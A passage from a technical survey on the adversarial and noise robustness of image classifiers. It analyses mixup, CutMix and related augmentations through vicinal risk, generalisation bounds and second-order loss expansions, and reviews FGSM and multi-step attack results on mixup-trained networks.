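$$R_{\text{stat}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \nu_x}\, \ell(f(x'), y).$$

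Here $\nu_x$ is the distribution of perturbed inputs around $x$. Replacing $P$ with the training examples gives the vicinal risk for a vicinity that keeps the label. Chapelle and colleagues used noise to better estimate the risk on clean inputs, whereas Wang and colleagues aim for accuracy on noisy inputs and add noise at test time too.

Adversarial risk can favor the worse of two networks when the only concern is random noise. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one diagnostic network withstands every small change to 80% of patients' images but often misclassifies the other 20% under random noise. A second network withstands 95% of random perturbations overall but has adversarial examples near many more images. A hospital that faces only scanner noise should prefer the second network. Wang and colleagues do not offer their measure as a substitute for adversarial risk or as a way to train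 networks against attackers.

A requirement between the average and the maximum is that the network handle all but a small share $\rho$ of the perturbations. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls this probabilistically robust learning, which aims to balance average and worst-case performance. In the earlier example, with the boundary at 0.3 and $\sigma = 0.1$, noise causes an error 0.13% of the time, so the classifier meets the requirement if $\rho$ is 1% but not if it is 0.1%.

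Lowering $\rho$ moves the requirement towards adversarial robustness, but in high dimensions $\rho$ has to be extremely small to get close. If we shrink the noise in that example to a typical length of 0.5, an $L_2$ attacker with radius 0.5 succeeds easily, since the boundary is only 0.3 away. The noise crosses the boundary with a probability below $10^{-240}$, which is too small for any practical test with random samples to detect.

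*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) defines a measure of robustness to random noise for a chosen noise level and significance level, and uses it to compare networks trained on five datasets. The MNIST network was the least robust, and the one trained on data about cancer deaths was the most.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a trained network can do on new inputs than on its training data. Zhang, Hsieh and Tao, whose general formula covers both noise and mixup, proved such bounds for vicinal risk minimisation. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a large enough number of examples $n$, with probability at least $1 - t$, every function $f$ in the class satisfies

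$$R(f) \le R_\nu(f) + 4\,\Omega_\nu + \sqrt{\frac{32\,\big(\ln \mathcal{N} + \ln (2/t)\big)}{n}}.$$

The covering number $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the class by how many functions are needed to approximate all the others. The term $\Omega_\nu$ measures the effect of the vicinity. It is the largest difference, over a limited set of functions, between the expected loss on real inputs and on virtual ones.

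If $\Omega_\nu$ is negative, the bound is tighter than the corresponding one for ERM. This happens when the virtual examples are harder than the real ones for all the functions in the set. For example, if the loss curves upwards on average for each of these functions, then by the noise expansion Gaussian noise raises it by $(\sigma^2/2)\, \text{tr}\, H$, and $\Omega_\nu$ is negative. If the vicinity is poorly chosen, $\Omega_\nu$ is positive, but a small class of functions can still keep the bound low. This agrees with the two factors that Chapelle and colleagues named.

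Like the classical guarantee for ERM, the bound limits only the average loss on unaltered inputs, not the adversarial loss. For large networks, it may also be too loose to be informative about ordinary accuracy. If $\ln \mathcal{N}$ is roughly the number of parameters, the square-root term is about 25 for a million-parameter network trained on 50,000 images, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

Zhang, Hsieh and Tao also argue that mixup's virtual examples approximate $P$ accurately when the training set is large and $\alpha$ is suitable, and conclude that mixup outperforms ERM. They state this in a remark, not a theorem. A large training set helps less than it seems to, because mixup draws the second image from the whole set, so the line segments between cats and dogs do not get shorter as the set grows. Only a small $\alpha$ keeps most virtual examples close to real ones.

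Wang and colleagues derive a bound for accuracy on noisy inputs rather than clean ones. The gap between training and test risk grows at most with the logarithm of the network's width, as it does for ordinary risk. For adversarial risk, they cite a result by Yin and colleagues that the complexity measure used in such bounds grows at least with the square root of the input dimension. A large complexity measure does not prove that the gap is large, but Wang and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 agrees with the theory. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell from 67.3% on training images to 40.1% on test images, while the gaps for clean and noisy accuracy were at most about 8 percentage points.

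Noisy accuracy does not always carry over so well to new images. Ford and colleagues' network, trained at $\sigma = 0.15$, had a gap of 22 points. Its noise was more than twice as strong as the strongest in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. The gap matters for randomised smoothing, which needs accurate votes on new images to certify anything and strong noise to certify large radii.

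## What the mathematics of mixup shows about robustness

To first order, Gaussian noise has no effect on the average loss, because it pushes an input up the slope of the loss as often as down it. Mixup always pushes an input towards other training examples, so its first-order effect does not cancel. *How Does Mixup Help Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to connect mixup to the adversarial loss. Its theorem covers two-class linear classifiers and ReLU networks that have no bias parameters and classify every training example correctly. For these models, an approximation of the mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the adversarial loss within a certain radius. The protection this implies depends on the size of that radius and the quality of the two approximations.

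### Mixup with unmixed labels

The proof starts by getting rid of the mixed labels. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss on a mixed example splits into two parts. For a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog, it is 0.7 times the loss for the label "cat" plus 0.3 times the loss for the label "dog", both on the same picture. Mixup draws every pair in both orders, so one can collect all the parts that carry the label of example $i$. Each part has a weight equal to that example's share of the picture, so mixtures in which its share is large count for more. If $\lambda$ originally follows a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\alpha$, the reweighted share follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha + 1$ and $\alpha$. Write $a$ for the share of the other picture and $r$ for a training input drawn at random. The mixup risk is then

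$$R_{\text{mix}}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{a, r}\, \ell\big(f(x_i + a(r - x_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

This step is exact. Mixup turns out to be a vicinity that keeps the label, as Gaussian noise does, but its displacements point at other training images. The other picture's average share is

$$\bar{a} = \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha + 1},$$

which is 1/7 at $\alpha = 0.2$, 1/3 at $\alpha = 1$, and just under 1/2 when $\alpha$ is very large. Some of these virtual examples look mislabelled. At $\alpha = 1$, the label belongs to the fainter of the two pictures a quarter of the time.

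*On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) breaks mixup down differently. It treats each mixed image as a shifted version of the image with the larger share, and separates the average shift from the random remainder. At $\alpha = 1$ the larger share averages 3/4, so mixup amounts to standard training on images moved a quarter of the way towards the average training image, with zero-mean noise added. The labels move towards their average by the same fraction. With ten equally common classes, the 1 in a label becomes 0.775 and each 0 becomes 0.025, which is a form of label smoothing, an older technique against overconfident predictions. Because the network trains on images moved towards the average, Carratino and colleagues moved the test images in the same way, and found that this improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy.

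### The three added terms

For two classes, let $f(x)$ be a single score that is positive for class 1 and negative for class 0, and let $p_i$ be the probability of class 1 that the network assigns to example $i$. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{f}) - yf$, with $y$ equal to 0 or 1. Zhang, Deng and colleagues expand it to second order in $a$, as in the calculation for Gaussian noise. If the training inputs average to zero and have covariance matrix $C$, the mixup risk is approximately the empirical risk plus three terms:

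$$R_1 = \frac{\bar{a}}{n} \sum_{i} (y_i - p_i)\, \nabla f(x_i) \cdot x_i,$$

$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2n} \sum_{i} p_i (1 - p_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top \big(C + x_i x_i^\top\big) \nabla f(x_i),$$

$$R_3 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2n} \sum_{i} (p_i - y_i)\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[(r - x_i)^\top\, \nabla^2 f(x_i)\, (r - x_i)\big].$$

The random partner $r$ averages to zero, so mixing pulls $x_i$ towards the origin on average, and $R_1$ measures, to first order, how much this raises the loss. $R_2$ penalizes the squared slope of the score, and $R_3$ involves the curvature of the network.

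A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and $R_3$ vanishes. If the network also has no bias parameters, then $\nabla f(x) \cdot x = f(x)$. For a correctly classified example, $y_i - p_i$ has the same sign as $f(x_i)$, so the example's contribution to $R_1$ is positive.

### From the mixup loss to the adversarial loss

An attacker with a small $L_2$ radius $\eta$ moves straight along the gradient of the score. To second order, this raises the loss on example $i$ to

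$$\ell_i + \eta\, |p_i - y_i|\, \lVert \nabla f(x_i) \rVert_2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, p_i(1 - p_i)\, \lVert \nabla f(x_i) \rVert_2^2.$$

The attacker's gain has the same form as $R_1 + R_2$, and the two can be matched term by term. Choose the radius

$$\eta_i = \bar{a}\; \lvert \cos(\nabla f(x_i), x_i) \rvert\; \lVert x_i \rVert_2,$$

where the cosine measures how closely the gradient lines up with the input itself. At this radius, the first-order gain equals the example's contribution to $R_1$. The second-order gain is no larger than its contribution to $R_2$, because $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ is at least $\bar{a}^2$ and the covariance matrix can only add to the penalty. The approximate mixup loss is therefore at least the approximate adversarial loss.

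The theorem does not state that the inputs must average to zero, but its proof in the appendix assumes it. *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (Park, Yun and Chun, 2022) states the condition explicitly and points out that engineers usually normalise their data. Normalisation often subtracts one value per colour channel, which centres the data only roughly. The condition matters because mixing pulls each example towards the average training image, whether or not that average is zero. Suppose 90% of the examples have a score of $+2$ under a linear classifier and the rest have $-2$. The average score is 1.6, so mixing pulls the majority examples down only a fifth as far as it would if the average were zero, and the radius is also a fifth as large.

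### How large the radius is

For a linear classifier without a bias, the score is $w \cdot x$ and the margin of an input is $\lvert w \cdot x \rvert / \lVert w \rVert_2 = \lvert \cos(w, x) \rvert\, \lVert x \rVert_2$, so the radius in the theorem is $\bar{a}$ times the margin. The radius is a third of the margin at $\alpha = 1$ and less than half the margin for every $\alpha$.

No attack within half the margin can change a linear classifier's prediction, whatever the training method. The theorem limits how much the loss can rise at a radius where the classifier was already safe, and that radius grows or shrinks with the classifier's margin. The inequality also holds for every set of parameters that fits the training data, including those ERM would find, so it gives no reason to expect larger margins from mixup than from ERM.

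For linear classifiers, one can prove the inequality without approximation. Mixing example $i$ with a random partner multiplies its score by $1 - \bar{a}$ on average, because the partners' scores average to zero. The loss is convex in the score, so the average loss over the mixtures is at least the loss at the average score. An attacker who moves the input by $\bar{a}$ times its margin produces the same score.

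For example, if the weight vector has length 4 and half the examples score $+2$ and the other half $-2$, every margin is 0.5. At $\alpha = 1$ the radius is 0.17, and an attack of that length lowers a score of 2 to 1.33. This raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.23, which is still below the mixup loss of 0.32, and the prediction doesn't change.

For a ReLU network without biases, the radius is $\bar{a}\, \lvert f(x_i) \rvert / \lVert \nabla f(x_i) \rVert_2$. The fraction is the linearised margin, the distance at which the score would reach zero if the slope stayed constant. Zhang, Deng and colleagues also state a single radius for the whole training set, which depends on the smallest cosine between any input and its gradient. In an experiment with 100 random points in ten dimensions, the smallest cosine for a small ReLU network rose from about 0.00002 to 0.061. At $\alpha = 1$, the final value gives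 a common radius of 2% of the length of an input. Several points had cosines above 0.8. With mixup, as with standard training, the cosine tends to grow because raising the scores lowers the loss further once all the examples are classified correctly, and the score is the product of the gradient's length, the input's length and the cosine.

The result carries over to $L_\infty$ attacks, but it then requires a larger margin. Changing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of up to 1.74, so at $\alpha = 1$ the theorem covers this attack only where the linearised margin exceeds 5.2. Much smaller attacks, with an $L_2$ radius of 0.25, fooled the standard network of Ilyas and colleagues on about nine in ten CIFAR-10 test images. Zhang, Deng and colleagues limit their claim to small attacks, which they say tend to be single-step ones.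 In their only attack experiment, which used FGSM, the mixup network was more robust than a standard one.

### How good the approximations are

Zhang, Deng and colleagues checked the expansion by training logistic regression and a small ReLU network on "two moons", a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents in the plane. The approximate and exact mixup losses stayed close throughout training. Park and colleagues repeated the check for logistic regression and got the same result.

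This may not hold for image classifiers trained to perfect accuracy. No straight line separates the two moons, so the scores of logistic regression stay moderate. When a network separates its training data, its scores can grow without limit, and the approximation then becomes inaccurate. In the example above, multiplying all the weights by five changes the scores from $\pm 2$ to $\pm 10$ without moving the boundary. The approximate mixup loss falls from 0.28 to 0.001, while the true loss rises from 0.32 to 0.46.

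The reason is that the expansion uses only the slope and curvature of the loss at the training examples. When the scores are very large, the loss is almost flat there, but it is steep halfway between a cat and a dog, where many of the mixtures lie. Minimising the approximate loss on separable data would therefore push the scores to infinity, as ERM does, whereas true mixup training penalises such scores. The approximate loss does not capture this difference between mixup and ERM. The difference is in confidence, however, and multiplying the weights by five raises confidence without changing any margin.

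### Whether mixup enlarges the margin

The term $R_2$ can be positive even when mixup produces the same gradients as ERM, as happens in a linear model with squared error. The expansion covers squared error, and $R_2$ is positive for any model with a nonzero slope. But mixing leaves the mean of the data unchanged and multiplies the covariance of the inputs, and their covariance with the labels, by the same factor, which is 2/3 at $\alpha = 1$. The weights that minimise squared error depend only on the ratio of these two covariances, so mixup leads to exactly the same linear model as ERM, with the same margins. Gaussian noise, by contrast, turns the same problem into ridge regression and shrinks the weights.

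Chidambaram and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training* that mixup and standard training lead to the same classifier for a large class of linear models and linearly separable datasets. Any gain in robustness must therefore come from how mixup shapes a non-linear boundary.

They also have a positive result, which Park and colleagues extend to other ways of mixing. It concerns classifiers that minimise the expected mixup loss and are flexible enough to give the best answer at each mixed point separately. Such a classifier assigns a point produced by some mixture to class $i$ if the point lies closest to class $i$ however one writes it as a mixture, and no mixture of other classes produces it. This can hold for points up to half the distance from class $i$ to the nearest other class, which is the largest margin one could hope for.

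The guarantee covers only points that are mixtures. With a finite training set, these points lie on line segments between training images, and together the segments fill none of the volume around an image. The theorem does not constrain a real network's outputs off the segments, and an attacker is free to move an image there.

### Directions in which the data hardly vary

The mixup loss penalizes slope far more in some directions than in others. In $R_2$, the covariance matrix $C$ weights the slope in each direction by the variance of the training data in that direction. If the variance is 10,000 times smaller in one direction than in another, this part of the penalty is also 10,000 times smaller for the same slope. The rest of $R_2$ and all of $R_1$ depend only on the slope along the input itself. Mixup therefore barely penalizes slope in a direction that is at right angles to the input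 and in which the data hardly vary. The attacker's gain, however, depends on the length of the whole gradient, which weights all directions equally.

The exact mixup loss has the same problem as the approximation. Suppose two features both separate the classes perfectly, one with values of $+1$ and $-1$ and the other with values of $+0.01$ and $-0.01$. One classifier puts a weight of 1 on the first feature, and another puts a weight of 100 on the second. They give the same score to every training example and to every mixture, so their exact mixup losses are equal at every $\alpha$, even though the first classifier has a margin of 1 and the second a margin of 0.01.

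ERM can't tell these two classifiers apart by their loss either, although its bias towards small weights favours the first. Gaussian noise does tell them apart. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise shifts the first classifier's score by about 0.1 and the second's by about 10, which ruins it. Noise has a fixed size in pixel units, as attacks do, while mixup measures every direction by the spread of the data. The rewriting by Carratino and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, since the covariance of the noise in their version is

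$$\frac{1}{48}\,(x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top + \frac{1}{12}\, C$$

at $\alpha = 1$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average training image.

In MNIST, an extreme case, some pixels near the corners are black in every training image, and so in every mixture. The weights on those pixels have no effect on the mixup loss, so an attacker who brightens the pixels can exploit the weights' initial values. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so fine patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next vary much less than broad areas of light and dark. The useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe could well include such patterns.

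The same weighting also helps with ordinary accuracy. Zhang, Deng and colleagues derive a generalisation bound for linear models whose complexity term grows with the number of directions in which the data vary, instead of the number of pixels. The bound is therefore tighter when the data vary in few directions, which is also when the penalty leaves the most directions unpenalised.

### Bends in the network

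The approximate adversarial loss treats the network as linear around each training example. But a ReLU network's gradient changes wherever a hidden unit switches on or off, and if an attacker can reach many of these changes, the linearised margin may be far larger than the true one. A slightly modified version of the fragile network from the discussion of implicit bias shows how this can happen.

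That network has 10,000 hidden units of the form $\max(0,\; 0.01\,u_j)$. Half of them raise the output, which favours one class, and half lower it, which favours the other. Example $i$ has the value 100 in coordinate $i$. If every other coordinate is $-0.01$ instead of zero, the data average to zero and the network meets all the conditions of the theorem for ReLU networks. On each example one unit is active, the output has size 1 and the correct sign, and the slope is 0.01, so the linearised margin is 100 and the radius at $\alpha = 1$ is 33. But adding 0.05 to each of the opposite class's 5,000 coordinates, a change of length 3.5, activates 5,000 more units and moves the output from $+1$ to $-1$.

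The inequality still holds here, but it relates two approximations that both ignore the inactive units. These units would not affect actual mixup training either. A mixture of two examples has large values in two coordinates and $-0.01$ in all the others, so it never switches on more than two units. The network's output therefore moves in an almost straight line from one example to the other, which keeps the mixup loss low. With the logistic loss and $\alpha = 1$, the fragile network has a mixup loss of about 0.44, compared with about 0.53 for the robust network from the same comparison, whose units stay off until their coordinate passes 50. The robust network's loss is higher because its output falls to zero halfway between two examples of the same class.

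As a compromise, each unit could stay off until its coordinate passed 1. The shortest change that brings an output to zero would then grow from about 2 to about 20, while the mixup loss would barely change. So mixup does not prevent a much more robust network, but in this example its loss does almost nothing to steer training toward one. In the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, too, an attacker can change the evidence for all the clusters at once, while mixing two examples changes it for only two.

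### CutMix and other ways of mixing

*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) replaces a rectangular region of one image with the corresponding region of another, and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. Park and colleagues describe both CutMix and mixup with one formula, in which each pixel $j$ has its own weight $M_j$, which averages $\lambda$. In mixup every $M_j$ equals $\lambda$, while in CutMix $M_j$ is 0 inside the pasted rectangle and 1 outside.

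Since the average weight is the same, $R_1$ does not depend on the method. The penalty on the slopes does. In $R_2$, the product of the slopes at pixels $j$ and $k$ now has the coefficient

$$a_{jk} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1 - M_j)(1 - M_k)\big].$$

For mixup, this is $(1-\lambda)^2$ for every pair of pixels. For CutMix, it is the chance that the rectangle covers both pixels, which is high for neighbours and low for distant ones. Park and colleagues measured the slopes of networks trained on small ImageNet pictures and found that CutMix indeed reduced the products of slopes at nearby pixels more than mixup did.

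CutMix therefore penalises more strongly the fine patterns that mixup leaves almost unpenalised. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in a 32 by 32 picture each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98, with $\lambda = 0.5$. For a gradient of length 1 that raises one pixel and lowers the other, the covariance part of mixup's penalty is proportional to $0.25 \times (1 - 0.98) = 0.005$. With CutMix, the figure is about 0.03, because the edge of the rectangle sometimes falls between the two pixels and breaks up their correlation. CutMix thus penalises this fine pattern about six times as strongly as mixup does, but it penalises a smooth pattern, in which both pixels rise together, only about twice as strongly. A mask that chose each pixel independently would raise the figure for the fine pattern to about 0.26.

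This suggests that CutMix should resist attacks built from fine patterns somewhat better than mixup, and it did better in Park and colleagues' only adversarial test, an FGSM attack on ImageNet. Their theorem on robustness does not predict this difference. It gives the same inequality as Zhang, Deng and colleagues, but for any mask, and with a radius that can't exceed mixup's. As printed, the theorem also assumes that the inputs have at most a certain length, but the proof needs them to have at least that length.

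The best mask depends on the task. Park and colleagues trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, once with crops that made the objects small and once with crops that made them large. CutMix was more accurate on small objects (64.4%, against 58.3% for mixup), while mixup was slightly more accurate on large ones (67.7%, against 67.0% for CutMix). The better method also depended on how the test images were damaged. On the full ImageNet task, CutMix was more accurate when a block hid the centre of the picture (71.5%, against 60.3% for mixup), and mixup was more accurate on a set of common corruptions such as noise (51.7%, against 44.2% for CutMix).

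The formula also applies when the mask is chosen for each pair of images, as in methods that keep the most informative region of each image, but its terms no longer have a simple interpretation. The analysis does not directly cover Manifold Mixup, which mixes hidden-layer activations.

### Boundary thickness

*Boundary Thickness and Robustness in Learning Models* (Yang et al., 2020) measures the thickness of a decision boundary along a line segment between two inputs that the network assigns to different classes, such as images of a cat and a dog, or an image of a cat and an adversarial version of it. The thickness is the length of the part of the segment where the difference between the two class probabilities stays within a chosen range, such as 0 to 0.75. A boundary is thin if the network switches abruptly from one confident prediction to another.

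Mixup encourages a thick boundary along the segments it trains on. If the network gives the cat a probability of $\lambda$ and the other class $1 - \lambda$ at each point of the segment, the difference between the two is $2\lambda - 1$. This difference lies between 0 and 0.75 when $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 0.875, which is 37.5% of the segment. Yang and colleagues show that maximising thickness is closely related to mixup training. In their experiments, networks with thicker boundaries were more robust to both adversarial attacks and ordinary corruptions.

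A boundary can become thicker without the margin growing, however. Suppose the score along a segment is $k$ times the distance from the boundary. The difference between the probabilities is then between 0 and 0.75 over a length of $1.95/k$. Dividing all the scores by ten makes the boundary ten times as thick without moving it, so an attacker needs the same change as before. The scores also vary more gently, which can lead to gradient masking.

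Yang and colleagues also propose noisy mixup, which adds images of pure random noise to the training set as a class of their own and mixes them with the real images. They report that this thickens the boundary further and makes networks more robust than ordinary mixup does. The covariance argument may explain this. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so when the partner $r$ is a noise image, the displacement $a(r - x_i)$ has a component in the directions where real images hardly vary. When the loss is rewritten with unmixed labels, part of it then requires the network to keep its answer while the input moves in those directions. Noisy mixup thus combines mixup's vicinity with a Gaussian one, but it has the same weakness as random noise, which rarely comes close to the worst direction.

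### Misleading mixtures

Mixup labels a mixed image according to the two images that went into it, so another pair may produce nearly the same image with a different label. Chidambaram and colleagues construct a simple dataset on which this conflict is so severe that a classifier with the lowest possible mixup loss fails to fit the original training examples.

Mixup can make a classifier get one of its own training examples wrong, as a case with three examples on a line shows. The training set has a cat at 0, a dog at 1 and another cat at 2, and $\alpha$ is so large that $\lambda$ is always close to one half. Two of the nine ordered pairs mix the two cats and produce a point labelled "cat" almost exactly where the dog is. Only one pair, the dog with itself, produces a point labelled "dog" there. The mixup loss at that point is lowest when the classifier gives "cat" a probability of about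 two thirds, so it gets the dog wrong. At $\alpha = 1$ the mixtures of the two cats spread over the whole segment, and a flexible enough classifier can still get the dog right. But it then has to fit "cat" labels close to the dog on both sides, which leaves the dog a smaller margin.

Three photographs almost never lie on a line in pixel space, and the positive theorem rules out such conflicts by assuming that mixtures of other classes do not produce the point in question. Milder conflicts may still add up over a long training run. Jin and colleagues report in their survey that on many datasets the test error of mixup networks follows a U-shaped curve, rising again after many passes through the data. In the explanation they cite, from Liu and colleagues' *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023), mixing adds noise to the labels, and the network learns the clean patterns first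 and fits the noise later.

This result concerns accuracy on unaltered images. It could also matter for robustness, because Sanyal and colleagues found that networks became much easier to attack once they had fitted wrong labels. Mixup discourages a network from memorising wrong labels already in the dataset, but it also adds noisy labels of its own. If the two kinds of noise have similar effects, a network trained with mixup for too long may lose some of the robustness it had earlier in training.

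## Attacks on networks trained with mixup

The theory connects mixup to the adversarial loss only for small attacks, and it doesn't guarantee that mixup enlarges the margin. Trained networks could still be more robust than the theory guarantees, and several research groups have attacked them to find out. Networks trained with mixup look much more robust than standard ones under single-step attacks, but most of this advantage disappears when the attack takes more steps.

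### The test in the original mixup paper

Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two with ERM and one with mixup. They let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 4, a faint change on a scale of 0 to 255. FGSM made the change in one step, while I-FGSM spread it over ten equal steps.

In the white-box test, they attacked the mixup network and one of the ERM networks using each network's own gradients. In the transferred test, they made adversarial examples against one ERM network, then tested the other ERM network and the mixup network on them. The table gives the error rates. Top-1 error counts an image as wrong if the network's top prediction is wrong, and top-5 error counts it as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's top five predictions.

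| Attack | ERM, top-1 error | Mixup, top-1 error | ERM, top-5 error | Mixup, top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | 90.7% | 75.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| I-FGSM, white-box | 99.9% | 99.6% | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| FGSM, transferred | 57.0% | 46.0% | 24.8% | 17.4% |
| I-FGSM, transferred | 57.3% | 40.9% | 18.1% | 11.8% |

For comparison, the same architecture had a top-1 error of about 22% with ERM and 21% with mixup on unaltered images.

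Zhang and colleagues summarise the first row by calling the mixup network 2.7 times more robust in terms of top-1 error. The number is actually a ratio of accuracies:

$$\frac{100 - 75.2}{100 - 90.7} = \frac{24.8}{9.3} \approx 2.7.$$

The ratio of the errors is only 1.2. When both accuracies are close to zero, their ratio can make a tiny difference look large. Under the white-box I-FGSM attack, the mixup network classified 0.4% of the images correctly and the ERM network 0.1%, so by the same formula mixup would be four times as robust. Zhang and colleagues rightly say that neither network is robust to that attack, and the mixup network had a slightly higher top-5 error.

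For the transferred attacks, "mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" describes mixup as 1.25 times more robust under FGSM and about 40% more robust under I-FGSM. Comparing errors gives nearly the same ratios as comparing accuracies, because both are fairly close to one half. The error ratios are 1.24 for FGSM and 1.40 for I-FGSM, and the accuracy ratios are 1.26 and 1.38.

These transferred results are real but hard to interpret. The white-box attack found an adversarial example against the mixup network for nearly every image, within the same radius. The transferred attack instead measures how many of one ERM network's adversarial examples also fool another network. The second ERM network was trained the same way as the first, so it probably shared more of its weak points than the mixup network did. This would match Li and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transfer poorly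 between networks trained by different methods.

A fairer test would also generate adversarial examples against a second mixup network, but Zhang and colleagues trained only one. *Manifold attack* (2020) reports the same advantage for mixup under transferred FGSM examples with a radius of 0.05, but it also generated them against an ERM network. Mixup adds almost no computation to training, so an attacker who suspected the target had used it could easily train a substitute the same way.

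### Why the gain disappears with more steps

Increasing the number of attack steps from one to ten raised the white-box error of the ERM network by 9.2 percentage points and that of the mixup network by 24.4. FGSM uses only the slope at the original image, so if the slope changes before the edge of the permitted region, FGSM can miss an adversarial example that a more careful search would find.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the attacker may change two pixels by amounts $a$ and $b$, each between $-1$ and $1$ in units of the perturbation radius. The network answers correctly as long as this score is positive:

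$$1 - 0.5a + 0.1b - 2ab.$$

At the original image, where $a = b = 0$, the score is 1. Raising $a$ slightly or lowering $b$ slightly reduces the score, so FGSM moves to $a = 1$, $b = -1$. The score there is 2.4, so the attack has increased the network's confidence in the correct class.

Suppose the attacker instead takes ten steps of 0.1. The first step leads to $a = 0.1$, $b = -0.1$. Raising $b$ now lowers the score, because the last term has begun to affect the gradient, so the attacker raises both pixels in every later step. The score turns negative at the eighth step and reaches $-1.02$ after the tenth, at $a = 1$ and $b = 0.8$, so an engineer who tested this image only with FGSM would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

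Higher accuracy under FGSM can therefore result from a loss that curves more near the image, even if the adversarial examples are no farther away. I-FGSM found an adversarial example within the radius for 99.6% of the images, so mixup cannot have moved many adversarial examples beyond it.

This shows only that nearly all the margins were smaller than the radius in both networks, so mixup may still have changed them. If mixup had increased a typical margin from a tenth of the radius to a fifth, the error would still have been close to 100%. Researchers need a smaller radius to detect such a difference.

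Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to mixup penalising the gradient of the loss in the most plausible directions, meaning towards other training images. They measured gradients at points between pairs of CIFAR-10 training images and found smaller ones in the mixup network. That network also less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image. But mixup trains on these points, so the measurement is weak evidence of how the network responds to the small changes in other directions that an attacker can use.

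### Manifold mixup, CutMix and later variants

*Manifold Mixup* (2018) moves the mixing inside the network. During training, it picks a layer at random, runs two images through the network up to that layer, and averages their activations with weight $\lambda$. It mixes the labels in the same proportion and runs the mixed activations through the remaining layers. Ordinary mixup is the special case in which the chosen layer is the input.

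The paper's hypothesis is that the virtual examples may overlap with some adversarial ones, which would force an attacker to search more directions and use more computation. It doesn't predict general robustness, because mixing covers only some of the directions around an example. FGSM tries very few directions, so the effect should be clearest against it. The accuracies below are under a white-box FGSM attack. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

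| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 36.3% | not given | 21.5% |
| Mixup, $\alpha = 1$ | 71.5% | 40.7% | 57.0% |
| Manifold mixup, $\alpha = 2$ | 77.5% | 45.0% | 65.9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 56.1% | not given | 72.8% |

On CIFAR-10, both kinds of mixup seem to beat adversarial training against FGSM, although neither trains on adversarial examples. That alone is a reason to distrust FGSM as a measure of robustness. The comparison is also loose, because the adversarial training figures come from Madry's team and the table gives no radius. *Manifold Mixup* reports no significant improvement against PGD and other multi-step attacks.

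The results for CutMix show that FGSM tests are weak evidence of which method is more robust. CutMix did better than mixup in Park and colleagues' FGSM test on ImageNet. However, *S²-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports an FGSM error of 88.24% for CutMix with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, close to the worst of the six methods in its table. The paper's own method cuts patches from the most conspicuous parts of an image, blends them with fractal patterns and mixes them back into the same image, so the label can stay the same. It also switches at random between this procedure and ordinary mixing methods, including mixup and CutMix. Its FGSM error was 72.52%, compared with 75.66% for AdAutoMix, the best of the older methods in the table.

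The table has no row for ERM or plain mixup, so it can't show whether any of these methods is more robust than standard training. It also includes no multi-step attack. In an appendix, Islam and colleagues report much higher errors on a second adversarial test: 97.4% for mixup, 97.0% for CutMix and 89.2% for their own method. They don't name the attack used.

Islam and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect robustness. They treat the fractal patterns as random changes with an average of zero and expand the vicinal loss to second order. As with Gaussian noise, the slope term cancels out, leaving a penalty on the curvature of the loss. They use this to explain why their method improved on AdAutoMix by 3.14 percentage points under FGSM but only 1.19 on clean images. However, FGSM attacks by following the slope of the loss, which this penalty does not include.

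*k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021), which mixes matched groups of $k$ examples, says it tests with FGSM because PGD attacks are so much more effective that they make any improvements "seem less relevant in practice". But a real attacker can take as many steps as they like, so the PGD result is the relevant one.

### Softened labels and gradient masking

Soft labels like those in mixup can by themselves make a network look robust. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) showed this for label smoothing, which softens the labels of unmixed images.

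Let $s$ be the amount of smoothing and $K$ the number of classes. The correct class then has a target probability of $1 - s + s/K$, and every other class has $s/K$. Write $M_i$ for the gap between the network's score for the correct class and its score for a wrong class $i$. Fu and colleagues rewrite the cross-entropy with a smoothed label as

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{-M_i}\Big) + \frac{s}{K} \sum_i M_i.$$

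The first term is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the gaps grow. The second term rises with the gaps. The two balance when every gap equals

$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{K(1-s)}{s}\right).$$

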